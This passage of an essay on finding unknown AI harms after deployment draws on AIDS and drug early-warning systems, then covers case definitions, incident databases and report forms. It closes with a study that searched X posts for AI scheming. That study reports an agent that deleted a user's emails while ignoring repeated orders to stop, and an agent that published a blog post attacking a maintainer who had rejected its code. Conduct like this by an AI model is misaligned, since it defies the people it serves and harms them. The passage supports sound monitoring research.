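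The CDC had already received a second sign through requests for pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia. The drug was not yet licensed, and the CDC was its only US source. The employee who distributed it noticed requests for similar patients in New York and told the agency's scientists. James Curran, who coordinated the CDC's task force on the disease, recalled in Healio (2006) that requests had come from California and New York for people with no underlying cancer or other condition.

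The drug service worked as a monitoring system, though nobody had designed it as one, because every request in the country passed through one office, where somebody knew what a normal request looked like. The AI equivalent might be a service that few people need unless something has gone wrong, such as a helpline for removing intimate images from the internet or a firm that recovers deleted files.

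After the June 1981 report, doctors in New York, San Francisco and other cities sent in more cases, and the CDC began work on a case definition. According to CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001), the agency published advice on prevention in March 1983, before anyone knew the cause. The original cluster gave investigators a place to start but was a poor guide to who was at risk. By the end of 1982, they had also found cases among women, people who injected drugs, recipients of blood products, and infants.

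### Drug forums and poison centres

New recreational drugs are a closer match for AI, because the products change quickly and the first users are often enthusiasts. The European Union has run an early-warning system for them since 1997. EMCDDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* explains that most new drugs enter the system when a laboratory analyses a police or customs seizure. Laboratories across Europe then receive a formal notice of what to test for. The system had covered more than 860 substances by the end of 2021, and EMCDDA's successor, EUDA, counted 50 new ones in 2025.

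Chemical analysis makes these notices reliable but slow. *Analyzing the Open/Deep Web to Better Understand the New/Novel Psychoactive Substances* points out that official lists include a drug only after someone has seized, analysed and reported it, by which time online enthusiasts may already be discussing it.

To test how much earlier the discussion starts, American researchers compared Reddit posts with toxicology results for eight drugs between 2013 and 2020. Galoustian (2022) reports in *Online Forums Like Reddit Could Work as Drug Use Early Warning System* that users discussed seven of the eight before the drugs turned up in poisonings. For five, positive tests rose soon after posts did. Two others, carfentanil and flualprazolam, peaked in the toxicology results first. Posts about the eighth, 5F-MDMB-PICA, gave no useful warning, probably because users called it "Spice" or "K2". The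 researchers chose drugs that had already become notorious, so the result has the same hindsight problem as the AI timelines.

The US National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS) now tracks keywords in about 80 drug communities on Reddit, according to *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit*. *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary* (Móró and Rácz, 2013) describes Daath, a user-run Hungarian forum for people interested in psychedelics. Its members reported bad batches of ecstasy and cannabis cut with fine quartz sand before the media did. They also described cannabis-like effects from "Spice" long before laboratories found synthetic cannabinoids in it. Daath had more than 8,000 registered members, but only 564 wrote anything in the most recent year reported, so membership figures can greatly exaggerate the number of people who might report a harm.

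Poison centres take calls about every kind of poisoning, so they can notice a rise without first choosing a drug or community to follow. Law, Schier and colleagues (2015), in *Increase in Reported Adverse Health Effects Related to Synthetic Cannabinoid Use*, found that US calls about synthetic cannabinoids rose from 349 in January 2015 to 1,501 in April. The CDC received an alert on 6 April, before calls peaked in the middle of the month. By the end of May, calls had fallen almost to the previous year's level, so a quarterly report would have described the outbreak after it was over.

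None of these sources is enough alone. *Responding to reports of nitazene toxicity in Australia* recommends combining informal reports from users and frontline workers with laboratory confirmation. AI monitoring has no equivalent laboratory test for a complaint. The closest substitutes are reading the full transcript or trying to reproduce the behaviour on the same model version, and neither will show whether the user was harmed.

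### What makes a small group informative

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a group of *n* users who each have a monthly risk *p* will have at least one case in a given month with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 50,000 users with a monthly risk of 1 in 100,000, that probability is about 39%. If the harm is 20 times more common in the group, it exceeds 99.9%. Epidemiologists would call such a group *enriched* for the harm. With 20-fold enrichment, 50,000 people yield as many cases as a million ordinary users.

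But one case rarely alerts anyone, and many cases never become visible. This table uses the same group of 50,000 and adds the chance of at least five visible cases, the threshold suggested earlier for recording an alarm:

| Rate of harm in the group | Share of cases that someone posts about | Expected number of posts | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 0.5 | 39% | 0.02% |
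| 1 in 5,000 | All | 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 1 in 5,000 | Half | 5 | 99% | 56% |
| 1 in 5,000 | One in ten | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |

The expected number of posts is the size of the group, times the rate of harm, times the share of cases that someone posts about. A group where harm is 20 times as common as usual, but only one victim in 20 posts about it, would therefore be expected to produce no more posts than an ordinary group of the same size where every victim does.

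This gives five criteria for choosing a group. Intense use, vulnerability, weak safeguards, and access to new capabilities tend to raise the rate of harm. The fifth, willingness to talk, raises the share of cases that become known. These criteria often conflict. For example, vulnerable people may have the most to report but also the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

Nobody knows how enriched each group is for an unidentified harm, so the best response is probably to watch several groups that differ from each other. Suppose each of five groups has a 30% chance of being enriched for the next serious harm. If those chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one group is enriched. If all five are forums for similar companion apps, the chance is closer to 30%, which is the same reason Indonesia did not want two hospitals in similar provinces.

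Enrichment also makes the group's rate a poor guide to the rate among other users, so a team can't estimate the number of cases worldwide by multiplying that rate by the total number of users.

### Which AI users to watch

**Companion-app users** meet the criteria of intensity and vulnerability. A forum for a single app also makes it fairly easy to connect a change in users' mood with an update, as happened when Replika removed erotic role-play. Few other sources cover these users. *DelusionEval* argues that general collections of chat logs miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable people's use. The main weakness of these forums is that members who love a companion, and expect outsiders to laugh at them, may defend the app when it is hurting them. It therefore helps to look for lost sleep, spending and abandoned friendships as well as complaints.

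**Open-model and image-generation forums** matter because there may be no company able to notice problems. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that incident reporting should therefore cover the whole chain of businesses and people who deploy the model. Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025), in *Creative Underspheres and democratic challenges*, examined r/StableDiffusion, a Reddit forum for users of an image generator, and concluded that its exchanges pointed to risks that policymakers had not yet acknowledged. The study covered only one forum and did not count how many of those risks later caused harm. People on such forums share methods, so a newcomer can see what has become easy to do, but the victims, as with deepfakes, are mostly not on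 the forums.

**Users of autonomous agents** get new capabilities first and often remove the safeguards. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. Many of these users are programmers, who tend to describe failures in detail and keep logs. They would be a strong first group to watch, but perhaps not for long. Meta released an agent system called Muse in September 2026, and it soon had over four million users. Programmers who run agents in their own terminals may not have the same problems as people who let an agent manage their shopping, so a team should review its list of groups whenever a product like this reaches the mass market.

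**Support groups** offer the most detailed evidence, but it usually comes late. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on usable transcripts from 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some came through the Human Line Project support group, and others through announcements and word of mouth. Some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers excluded eight people's logs, including any that were not in English or did not appear to show delusions. That suited a study of how delusions develop, but a team looking for new harms should start with the kinds of logs this study excluded.

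A support group forms only after enough people recognise a common problem, so it is a poor place to discover a harm when it first appears. It may be a good place to discover new forms of that harm, for example when members start to mention a product that nobody there had mentioned before.

Some harms have no obvious community to watch. For example, people who act on a wrong medical answer in an AI summary at the top of a search page have no shared forum. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. It is better to look for these harms in places where injured people already go. A poison centre could ask callers whether an AI system had advised them, which would take a few seconds. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*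 (2026) proposes adding routine questions about AI to population health studies, alongside those on diet and exercise. It also warns that averages conceal harms concentrated in small groups. If a harm affects 1 in 500 members of a group that makes up 1% of users, it adds only 1 in 50,000 to the overall rate.

### Whether children give early warning

In *Children as Canaries*, Gilly (2025) makes the much stronger claim that harms to children from algorithms "reliably precede recognition of those same harms in adult populations", much as children show signs of lead poisoning at lower doses than adults. The proposed reasons are sensible. Children can't opt out of systems their schools adopt, they may trust a confident answer that an adult would doubt, and educational products collect a great deal of data about them.

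The three cases offered as evidence are weak. In the first, a school district in Lockport, New York, switched on facial recognition in May 2019, eight months before police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition match. This compares the start of a deployment among children with a harm to an adult. American police had used facial recognition for years before 2019, so comparing the start dates of both deployments would show that it was used on adults first.

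The second case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which began predicting child maltreatment in 2016 from records such as families' use of food stamps. But as Gilly acknowledges, that same year ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether adult defendants will reoffend. The parents are also arguably the people the Allegheny tool judges.

The third is Instagram. A Facebook presentation from March 2020 reported that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Gilly describes political polarisation and radicalisation among adults as "contemporaneous", so the claim is only that clinical evidence came from adolescents first. That could be just because researchers were studying adolescents.

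The choice of sources makes this pattern hard to avoid. Gilly took a vocabulary of harms from 40 documents about children, which are unlikely to mention harms that adults encountered first, and cross-referenced it with the AI Incident Database. Gilly names two exceptions, discriminatory hiring and job losses, and treats them as the limits of the theory. A fairer test would compile a list of harms without regard to age, then find the earliest child and adult case of each.

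Children are worth watching as a group because harm to them matters whether or not it predicts anything about adults. Schools are also unusually good places to monitor, because the number of pupils is known and a school counsellor sees many children and has some idea of what is normal. The counsellor's role is close to the doctor's in drug monitoring, and most chatbot use has nobody in that role.

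### Choosing warning signs in advance

Another approach is to decide what to watch for before deciding whom to watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose that experts first list the milestones that lead to some major effect of AI. The experts then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They choose as "canaries" the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only path to something important.

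To anticipate election manipulation, for example, they suggest asking people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. The answer might be that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then work out which advances would remove that obstacle, and regulators would monitor those advances.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that they had not tried the full method and that they drew their one worked graph, on the path to human-level AI, by themselves. The method also requires someone to have named the feared event in advance. An expert panel in 2021 might well have listed election bots, but probably not grief over a discontinued chatbot. The method could be more useful for deciding when to start watching a group. If experts agree that giving agents control of a computer makes many kinds of accident possible, the time to start reading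 agent users' forums is when agents first get that control.

An organisation called Sentinel employs forecasters to look for signs of global catastrophe in current events, and publishes a weekly brief. Its leaders list "AI psychosis cases on Reddit" among the threats it monitors, and describe a plan to track about 100,000 Reddit communities (rai and NunoSempere, 2025, in *Sentinel*). A shallow reading costs about 50 cents per community, so one pass would cost $50,000, their entire proposed budget for such model use. Their solution is to have a cheap model read everything and pass the interesting parts to a better one.

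Such breadth avoids having to guess which community will matter. But if the system wrongly flagged just one community in 1,000 each week, it would produce 100 false alarms a week for a team that had five part-time forecasters. A shallow reading is also likely to miss slang, which hid 5F-MDMB-PICA. Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.178 for its forecasts. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Sentinel's leaders admit that the score is hard to interpret because nobody controlled for the difficulty of the questions. The score also measures how well the team judges events it already knows about, which is a different skill from noticing them.

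A small team could reasonably compromise by reading three or four communities closely and using a broad, low-effort scan to find possible replacements. The expert method can help the team decide when to add a community.

### Objections to watching communities

People who post on a public forum usually expect only other members to read their posts, and someone who describes a breakdown there has not agreed to be included in government records. For most early detection, a team can store only counts and short paraphrases without usernames, and ask permission before it collects a transcript. The 19 people in the delusion study gave their logs voluntarily, under a procedure that an ethics board had approved. But requiring consent makes the sample smaller and less typical, and I see no way for a team to avoid this entirely.

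A warning about AI should name the exposure rather than the group where possible, because the group in which a harm first appears may have little to do with its cause, and stigma can do lasting damage. In its note on the first five AIDS cases, the CDC suggested a link with "some aspect of a homosexual lifestyle", although it also raised the possibility of a sexually transmitted disease. For an AI developer, "conversations lasting more than six hours" is a more useful description than "lonely users", and it is less insulting.

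Watching a group may drive its discussion into private channels. Daath lost some of its public discussion just because members made friends and moved to private messages, forming what Móró and Rácz call an "inner circle". People who feared exposure would have a stronger reason to leave. The best way to counter this is to give members something in return. The EMCDDA's operating guidelines for the EU's drug system include warnings to drug users among the possible responses to a dangerous substance. NDEWS (2025) includes community-based health experts in its network, alongside scientists and the directors of its local sites. Partnership can be slow, though. Daath had trouble being accepted as an official partner in Hungary's early-warning network, even though it had useful information.

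It makes no sense to partner with a forum whose members are hurting other people, for example by asking makers of sexual deepfakes to help design a monitoring programme. A team has a stronger case for reading such groups' public posts without asking permission, and it should decide beforehand what it will report to the police.

Watching users misses people who never used the system, such as those who appear in deepfakes or whom police arrest after a false match. I find this objection the hardest to answer. Drug monitoring offers a partial solution. NDEWS's *Reddit mentions of Pediatric Fentanyl Exposures* (2025) searched for posts about young people exposed to fentanyl, which other people could have written. A similar search could look for parents and teachers describing fake nude images of pupils. Some of the other cases would reach image-removal helplines and legal aid offices. Rejected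 job applicants may never learn that software made the decision, so finding those cases would probably require access to employers' records.

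## Writing a case definition and collecting reports

Parents, helplines and legal aid offices may describe the same harm in different words. Before combining their reports, a team needs a *case definition*, a written rule for which reports count as instances of a given harm. Otherwise, cases may appear to rise only because a new employee counts reports that the last one would have excluded.

In a disease outbreak, the case definition usually combines a description of the illness with limits on who, where and when. Investigators then sort cases into suspected, probable and confirmed by strength of evidence. At the start they count suspected cases, because laboratory results take time and missing a real case may do more harm than including a false one. Once they understand the outbreak better, they can be stricter.

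A case definition should leave out any risk factor the investigators want to test. If it required "conversations lasting more than six hours", every case would involve a long conversation, and the investigators couldn't tell whether long conversations are riskier than short ones.

### Chatbot-related delusions as a worked example

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it and that is not ordinary in their religion or community. In this illustrative definition, which is not an agreed standard, a case is a person of any age, in any country, who since January 2023 has developed a delusion, or had an existing one clearly worsen, while regularly using chatbots and discussing that belief with them.

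| Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suspected | The user, or someone who knows them, describes the belief and says that it began or worsened while the user was discussing it with a chatbot |
| Probable | The same, plus either a dated transcript in which the belief appears or an independent account from a second person |
| Confirmed | A dated transcript in which the belief appears, plus a diagnosis from a clinician who examined the person |

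The definition excludes fiction, role-play, deliberate tests of a chatbot, and mistakes that the user gives up when corrected. It includes people with a history of mental illness, because Østergaard's concern in 2023 was for people prone to psychosis. It doesn't require the user to be unhappy, because many of the Reddit users who posted about awakened personas were delighted.

A mother's report to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown" would count as a suspected case, or a probable one if she also had the chat log. The r/accelerate moderators' count of more than 100 banned users would add no cases because they didn't publish the underlying posts, but it would be a good reason to write to the moderators.

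*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. Based on the allegation alone, this is a suspected case. The suicide attempt makes the case more serious without making it more certain, so a team should record severity and certainty separately.

The persona posts are the hardest to classify, because the reader has to judge from a few paragraphs whether the poster is convinced or role-playing. Two people should classify each post independently. How often they disagree shows how much the count depends on who classifies the posts.

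"Confirmed" means the delusion and the conversations both happened. Whether the chatbot caused the delusion is a separate judgement. Few early reports will meet this standard. The first detailed case reports from clinicians appeared late in 2025, so a team that counted only confirmed cases would have found almost none for most of that year. It is better to publish the three counts side by side.

### From a definition to a countable question

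A count also needs a population and a period. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format called SORT, inspired by one doctors use to frame clinical questions. Its parts are the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. Together they form one question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

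For delusions, the question might be how many US adults who use a general-purpose chatbot at least once a week become probable cases per month. The risk event is becoming a probable case under the case definition. Changing "once a week" to "two hours a day" makes it a different question, and its answer isn't comparable with the first.

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count how many of these conversations each year include the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. Because the unit is the conversation rather than the person, someone who has ten such conversations can count ten times. Either unit can work if the team uses it consistently.

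The format also helps show when a question is too narrow. A question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would produce few full matches but many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need broadening. Someone looking for new harms should read the partial matches in any case, because a new harm may first look like an odd version of a familiar one.

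SORT can't find a harm nobody has thought of, because someone has to write down the risk event first. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

### Leaving room for harms nobody has named

A fixed definition makes counts comparable over time, but it can miss new forms of harm, which are what a team most wants to detect. Suppose someone had based a definition in 2023 on Østergaard's example of a user who believes a foreign agency is spying through the chatbot. Two years later, that definition would have missed people who believed they had awakened an AI or become a god.

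Categories of harm go out of date in the same way. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* started from ten categories based on work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and MIT had to add psychological harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system designed before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) to classify incidents by technology would now put most of them under "other".

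An "other" category is useful as long as somebody reads the reports in it. Two years after its public launch, for example, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that did not count as incidents because nobody had been hurt. One was a demonstration that small changes to a street sign could fool an image-recognition system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how the editors reviewed the backlog and created a new category, the *issue*, for harms that are yet to occur or yet to be detected.

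A small team could review the reports filed under "other" each month. If 10 of 200 reports fall there, two people can read all 10 in an hour. If four of those describe mourning for a discontinued chatbot, the team can write a provisional definition and search its older reports for more. A rise from 10 to 30 would be worth investigating even without an obvious pattern, because the categories may no longer fit what people report. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the reports classified under other categories, because busy staff tend to put an odd report in the nearest one. Grief over a chatbot could easily end up under "customer service".

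Changing a definition can also make cases appear to rise when they haven't. When the CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1993, the number of cases reported that year roughly doubled, although the epidemic had not doubled in size. A team can avoid such false jumps by numbering each version of a definition, keeping the original text of every report, and reclassifying the old reports whenever the definition changes. Language models have made reclassifying much less work than it was in 1993.

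### Incident databases

The easiest reports to get are those someone else has already collected. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. It covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents there in spring 2026, and by mid-November its incident numbers had reached 1828.

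Anyone can submit a report, but 123 named contributors sent 84% of 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors pass on articles they come across, though some use keyword alerts. Most entries draw on news stories, but recent ones also draw on a Japanese city's notice about a bus accident and a New York hospital's letter to patients about a privacy breach.

Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one, or is only an issue. They can also label it a *variant*, a repeat of a known incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harm. Editors using the AI Incident Database's guide are supposed to stop and consult more detailed rules if, for example, people dispute the date or whether AI was responsible.

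Some cases don't fit any rule for counting incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and each family could count as a separate incident. One incident number can therefore cover almost any amount of harm. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims, while incident 1825 is the Japanese bus that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

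The database can add incidents long after they happen. Atherton's list of incidents added between May and July 2026 includes the California case, from March 2025, and a February 2025 killing in Maine, in which the attacker's delusional state reportedly involved ChatGPT use. Both events happened before the press first covered chatbot delusions, but they were added to the database at least 13 months after they occurred. Atherton also explains that clusters of incidents may reflect what the editors were researching. The same batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because reports of election deepfakes prompted the editors to search older local press coverage.

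The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, takes the opposite approach. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects news stories automatically and uses language models to identify those that describe an incident (actual harm) or a hazard (plausible future harm). It contained about 14,500 entries in spring 2026 and 18,900 by mid-November. On 12 November, its newest entries were two days old.

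The monitor is fast, but it applies the term "incident" loosely. It labelled 850 job cuts at Qantas an incident, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components a hazard. It also tends to split one event into several entries, because it groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, while coverage of a serious case may continue for years. For example, an entry dated 10 November 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website in June, but the news that day was that Australia would set up a regulator in response.

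Anyone who uses these databases for a count has to read the entries, because some are duplicates and others are *composite entries*, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for their self-harm question. In the OECD monitor they found 77 full matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composites. The AI Incident Database had 12 full matches, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composites. One composite was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. When a language model estimated the number of harms behind each entry, the composites raised the total for those 12 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

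A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes public submissions. Its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. Requiring an event to be both sudden and public limits the definition's usefulness for early detection. A delusion that develops over months isn't sudden, and by the time a harm becomes public, much of the lead time is gone.

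MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. It applies five classification schemes, one of which rates each incident for 13 types of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers and reports that the tracker's classifier agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The classifications make the database much easier to search, but a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is only one piece of evidence, because both draw on the same reports.

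All these collections depend on someone recognising that AI was involved and publishing something about it. They also often lack the technical detail an investigator needs (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). For early detection, they are probably most useful as a record of known harms.

### Reports from the people affected

Asking people directly about harms avoids waiting for a journalist to report them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent reporting channel for each AI system, open to its users and to others it affects, such as users' families. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organisation could run the channel. That organisation would decide in advance what kind of pattern would trigger action, and look for patterns across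 the reports.

Dai and colleagues take as their model VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. Doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after the COVID-19 vaccines came into use. Researchers saw that the extra risk was mainly in younger men only later, when they analysed the VAERS reports together. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics who analysed those complaints found several patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that came from such patterns.

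Dai and colleagues also claim that individual reports reveal "unknown unknowns", the harms that no developer thought to test for. This is plausible and, if true, would be the best argument for such a system, but the evidence comes mostly from elsewhere. Their main AI example is the flattering GPT-4o update, which users exposed on Twitter without any reporting system, and they concede that this problem was unusually well suited to going viral. They contrast it with the "spiritual delusions" described on Reddit at about the same time, which led to no comparable response from OpenAI. They suggest that Reddit's individual stories were less persuasive than a wave of similar tweets. But they also acknowledge that undoing an update is much easier than treating a problem that builds up over weeks.

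A formal statistical test on the combined reports can limit the risk of a false alarm, but someone has to specify the pattern in advance, such as a bank's loan software rejecting one group of applicants more often than others. Grouping free-text reports by similarity can reveal patterns nobody expected, but it doesn't provide the same limit on false alarms. A system meant to detect unknown harms needs to group reports first, and can then run formal tests on the patterns it finds.

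Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI, so nobody can say how many people would take part. Some might send false reports to damage a company, and many more would never hear of the channel. People experiencing a delusion are unlikely to report it, so their families need access too. Users still need access themselves, as the Human Line Project's reports about Character.AI showed. Funding is also a problem for outsiders, since foundations often support such projects and then stop.

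### What developers can see

A developer can look for harm in conversations that nobody complained about. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio. According to Dai and colleagues, Clio sorts a batch of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using *k-means clustering*. This method treats each text as a point, with similar texts close together, and divides the points into a chosen number of groups, *k*, so that each point belongs to the group whose average is nearest. Claude then labels each group. The aim is to discover uses that Anthropic had not anticipated.

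Such a system includes users who are delighted with an awakened persona, whom a complaints channel would miss, but it could still overlook them. If it divides 100,000 conversations into 500 groups, the average group has 200, and ten conversations about awakened personas would probably end up in a larger group with a label like "philosophy of mind". A privacy rule that hides small groups, because they are the most likely to identify someone, could also hide a new harm when it first appears. Transcripts also don't show what happens after the conversation, such as whether the user lost a job or went to hospital.

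Companies also need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Yet they found that only six of 11 AI developers explicitly described a reporting channel in their published safety frameworks.

Outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to publish. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues had to apply that figure to every chatbot in their estimate, partly because Google had published nothing similar for Gemini by May 2026. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the result considerably. Without access to the conversations, outsiders can't try a different definition or look for cases that the company's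 software missed.

Privacy is one good reason to keep the conversations closed. Another reason is legal. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that people who sue a company must show that it harmed them, so their lawyers would want to obtain any honest internal record of harms. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says many companies instead keep "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

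As a compromise, an outside team could write the case definition and the company could run it on its own data. The company would return the number of suspected and probable cases, along with transcripts from users who had agreed to share them. The outside team would still have to trust the company to run the search properly, but it would choose what to look for.

### Designing the report form

Before writing a form, a team has to decide what the reports are for. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few tried both to learn from failures and to punish them, because people don't readily report mistakes to someone who can fine them. Pilots and other aviation workers send safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details. NASA has received more than two million of these reports since 1975. A similar system for railways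 attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so the design alone doesn't guarantee participation.

The reporting form should be where people will look for it. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For a chatbot, that suggests putting a report button inside the app and providing an independent address for people who don't trust the company.

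The case definition should also include near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and such events can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed the case of a law professor who recovered a year of lecture notes after Claude deleted them. Someone without a backup might lose such files permanently.

Sidhu and colleagues offer a full template, which is a good starting point for companies. It asks reporters to describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it, and lets them mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. But it also requires a full name and a model version, and has an optional question about the model's architecture. Someone who has just got a brother out of hospital is unlikely to know whether the chatbot was a transformer. A form for the public can manage with eight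 fields, shown here with an invented report:

| Field | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name of the app or website | ChatGPT, on a phone |
| Version | Model name shown on the screen, or "unknown" | Unknown |
| Date of event | When it began and when someone noticed, each marked known or estimated | Early March (estimated); noticed 20 March |
| Date of report | Filled in automatically | 14 June |
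| Setting | What the person was using it for, and how often | Help with spreadsheets, then physics every night |
| Outcome | What happened, and to whom, including people who never used the system | Brother is certain he has disproved relativity, and has left his job |
| Evidence | Transcript, screenshots or medical letter, or "none" | Exported chat |
| Contact | Any address that works, with no real name required | Sister's email |

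This would be a probable case under the definition above, because the sister describes the belief and a dated transcript shows it. A diagnosis would make it a confirmed case. She doesn't know the version, but the developer may be able to look it up from the app and the dates, which matters when a model can change without an announcement. A form with only one box for a date would miss the gap of more than three months between the first date and the last.

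The hardest choice on the report form is whether to require contact details. Fear of exposure is a main reason people don't report, but the team can't ask an anonymous reporter for a transcript. A reasonable default is to keep reporters' identities confidential by storing contact details separately and never publishing them, while still accepting anonymous reports from people who would otherwise send nothing. Each report should get a case number, so that a woman who reports harm to her brother can add a diagnosis later without the team counting him twice.

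## Searching public posts for new kinds of harm

Many people who wouldn't fill in a report form will post a screenshot when an AI system does something alarming. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched such posts on X for scheming, which researchers had mostly seen in laboratory tests. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

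They define *scheming* as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system need only act against people's intentions or hide something from them. A coding agent that deletes a protected folder can therefore count even if it hides nothing.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a word from at least one of two lists. One list had words for deception and disobedience, and the other had expressions of shock, surprise or fear. The second list brought in many irrelevant posts, but it is probably better for finding new harms, because people can be shocked by something that has no name yet.

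The image or link was meant as evidence. A shared-chat link leads to the AI company's copy of the conversation, so a user can't doctor it. A screenshot is easier to fake, but it can show what an agent did outside a chat window.

A cheap language model then screened every post, with instructions to keep anything borderline. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of the remaining posts and scored each from 0 to 9. It was instructed to give a 0 to any post without a transcript and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that probably didn't have an innocent explanation.

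| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The last step, removing duplicates, mattered because 112 of the 895 posts were about one event. An OpenClaw agent had cleared hundreds of emails from a user's inbox while ignoring repeated orders to stop. The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that named the same product and action within 60 days, if the texts were at least loosely similar.

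The second rule treated six people's losses of different data to Claude between December and March as one incident, until a review separated them. The review made the opposite mistake with five posts about the coding service Replit. It counted them as five incidents, although the researchers describe two as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up. These errors barely change the total, but software can confuse a common harm with a viral story because both produce many posts about the same product doing the same thing.

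A filter built to find one harm can miss another. The scoring instructions exclude long role-play about sentience or "breaking free", and posts by users who seem paranoid. These exclusions make sense in a search for scheming, but they would have removed most of the early Reddit posts about awakened personas.

### What the posts contained

The only incident to score 8, the highest score given, began when an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

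The case is serious because the agent took several steps to pressure a person who controlled widely used software. But a public blog post is a very overt action. The case was also unusually likely to come to light, because the victim knew exactly what had happened, understood the technology and had his own blog.

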